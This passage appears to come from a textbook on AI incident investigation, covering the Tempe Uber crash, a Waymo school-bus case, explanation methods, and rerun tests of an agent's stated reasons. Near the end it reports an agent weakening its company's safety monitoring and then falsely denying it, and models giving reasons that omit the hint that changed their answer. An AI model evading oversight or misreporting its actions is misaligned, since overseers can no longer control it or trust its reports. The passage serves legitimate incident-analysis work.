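These tests explain why the model correctly raised the alert, but not how the theft happened. Without the unrecognised name, the model would not have raised the alert, and the intruder would still have stolen the files. To explain the theft, the analyst has to find out how the intruder took over the scanner and why the centre let operators close alerts about it without seeing the scan schedule.

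### Whether the operator could have done better

The analyst next reconstructs what was on the operator's screen during the two minutes, which records the operator opened and how many alerts were waiting. The operator had time for one useful lookup and made it. The scan schedule would have exposed the attack, but it was in another program, and there was no sign on the screen that this scan was unusual.

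Since the analyst can't forget the outcome, colleagues who haven't heard about the theft are better judges of how hard the case was. The analyst can mix the alert with 20 ordinary ones from the same week and give ten operators two minutes for each. If three of the ten escalate it, the 95% interval for the share of all operators who would do so is 11% to 60%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that closing the alert was not a rare mistake. If nine of the ten escalate it, the analyst should look at what was different for the original operator, such as a longer queue or a worse screen.

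### The crash in Tempe

The most detailed public reconstruction of a model's part in an incident is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driven by Uber's software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The report traces the software's outputs almost to the moment of impact.

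Uber supplied the recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators also compared the car's movements in Uber's data with records from Volvo's control modules in the same vehicle, and the two matched. The check was important because Uber had an interest in the outcome.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
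| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Moving along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
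| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian early but never predicted that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it didn't alert the operator. Even then, it didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision altogether.

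The investigators explained the failed prediction from recorded outputs and the system's design rules, without feature scores, heat maps or any other local explanation. A heat map might have suggested why the system misclassified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

Uber reran the scene on software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had made several changes by then: the software kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing between junctions and no longer delayed braking. Because the single rerun included all these changes, it doesn't show which one made the difference.

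Volvo's simulation of its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, was more informative because it allowed for uncertainty about the woman's movements. Volvo ran 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors were perfect, so the real system might have done worse. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a car with the same system on a closed course, and the car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

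The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The sensors first detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, but the NTSB didn't assume the operator should have reacted then, because the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers usually watch their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping took about 2.1 seconds. The operator was looking down until about one second before impact.

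The evidence about visibility could have led investigators to judge the operator too leniently or too harshly. The car's video made the road look much darker than it was, so relying on it would have made the operator seem less at fault. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But the officer presumably knew someone would be there, so the test is weak evidence of when a driver at 44 mph would have noticed the pedestrian.

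The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB left the misclassification out of that statement, although its report criticises Uber for failing to manage the resulting risk. Investigators expected an experimental system to make such mistakes, so they asked why nothing else had prevented the crash.

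In another case, a person gave the wrong answer. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. There was no collision.

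The NTSB hasn't determined the cause of the Austin incident. An investigator would want to know what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and why the car could act on the answer while the stop arms were out. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, US regulators found that most reported incidents of Waymo cars passing school buses came after the company's software fix. The Austin incident also came after the fix. A software fix may not be enough if some of the errors come from people or the screen they use.

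### Explanation methods as forensic tools

Padovan and colleagues want investigators to add explanation methods to their usual forensic work. They compare the system's logs to a witness's statement and the explanation methods to an interview. The investigator first reconstructs events from the logs, then lists the questions that remain and chooses a test for each, using local explanations for questions about a single decision and global ones for questions about the system's general behavior. The investigator can also alter copies of the logged data to test a theory, such as whether a car would have behaved differently in better light.

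Explanations of a model's output matter more in some legal claims than in others. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show how someone's breach of duty led to the harm. Under the English rules on defective products that Padovan and colleagues describe, a claimant usually only has to show that the product didn't work as it should have. Brazilian consumer law also requires a link between the defect and the damage. An explanation can help the defence too, for example by showing that another driver caused a crash.

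Padovan and colleagues argue that these methods could let courts decide AI cases under existing law. *Decoding accountability* (Nnawuchi and George, 2025) reports that a proposed EU directive on AI liability was withdrawn, so courts in the EU may have to rely on existing law for now.

Padovan and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the proposal. A company can build a simple model that imitates its real one but appears fairer, then present the simple model as the explanation. They write that no algorithm can detect this on its own, so a human investigator has to look for it. Comparing the two models' outputs on new cases would help, but the models could agree on most cases and still differ on the one in court. Logs may also be incomplete, and filling the gaps with data from similar cases makes any conclusion about the case in court less certain.

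Padovan and colleagues also overstate how much investigators need explanation methods. In one invented example, a self-driving car swerves to avoid a reckless driver and hits someone else. They say only explanation methods can show whether the car had detected the other person or predicted the collision. The Tempe investigators answered similar questions from logged classifications and predicted paths. Explanation methods are more useful when the log records what the model decided but not which inputs mattered.

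The paper doesn't apply an explanation method to a real incident. It uses the Tempe incident as an illustration, but investigators there relied on logs. Scamardo has since combined explanation methods with forensic logging in a thesis on face recognition, though in experiments rather than a real investigation.

### A language model's account of itself

An analyst can ask a language-model agent why it closed an alert. The model generates its reply after the event, from the text available to it at that point. The reply may be accurate, but the analyst should treat it as a claim to be checked. The models that Young tested often gave reasons that omitted the hint that had changed their answer. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

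People's statements need checking too. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and her video-streaming account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

To review an agent's actions, the analyst needs its full instructions, the documents it retrieved, every command it ran and every result it received. The centre has to store these records where the agent can't change them. Suppose the agent reports, "I checked the inventory and closed the alert because the source was a scanner." The log can show whether the agent opened the inventory and what it found there, but not whether that entry was the reason it closed the alert.

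If an agent says it closed an alert because the inventory lists the device as a scanner, the analyst can test that reason by rerunning the agent with "scanner" changed to "laptop". The agent may give different answers to identical inputs, so the analyst needs to run each input repeatedly. If the agent closes the alert in 18 of 20 runs with "scanner" and 17 of 20 with "laptop", the entry probably had little effect on the decision. If it closes only 3 of 20 with "laptop", the stated reason is much more credible. The reruns must use the same version of the model as the original decision, which may be impossible if the vendor has retired it.

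### The analyst's skills

An incident analyst needs everything an operator knows about the task and the model, and also has to be able to:

- preserve records and show that nobody has altered them;
- reproduce an output with the right software, data and settings;
- design input changes that test one theory at a time, and repeat runs to measure random variation;
- interview people without leading them, and check their accounts against the records;
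- look for causes in staffing, screen design and company rules as well as in the model;
- judge a decision by what the operator could have known.

Few people have all of these skills, so a team is often more realistic. The developer's engineers may be the only people who can rerun the model, but an independent analyst should choose the tests and keep the originals.

The analyst also has to write for people who want different things from the findings. *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (Patel, 2026) reports what 26 people, including drivers, lawyers, first responders and AI developers, said they would want explained after a series of crashes in which a Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a parked emergency vehicle. Patel concluded that a good explanation depends mainly on what the person needs it for. The engineer who has to fix the login model may need the SHAP scores,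 while the shift manager needs to know that operators couldn't see the scan schedule.

### Returning the findings to training

Before adding a lesson, the centre should check whether a lack of knowledge caused the error. The NTSB ruled this out in the Tempe crash. The operator had completed a three-week course that covered pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and had driven the route 73 times with the system on. Uber expanded its training afterwards, but it also put a second person in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

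The operator at 10:41 didn't lack knowledge either, so the centre should first put the scan schedule on the screen. It shouldn't start escalating every scanner alert because of one theft. The theft raises the number of known attacks from the scanner from 5 to 6, which is still well below the level at which escalating every alert would be the better policy.

The incident can still become a practice case. Trainees should see the explanation exactly as the operator saw it, and learn about the theft only after they have decided. The instructor should include several harmless scanner alerts with the same highlighted features, and explain that the centre's records contain about 1,000 such alerts for every attack. Otherwise the course will teach trainees to judge the warning signs with hindsight, as the analyst did after the theft.
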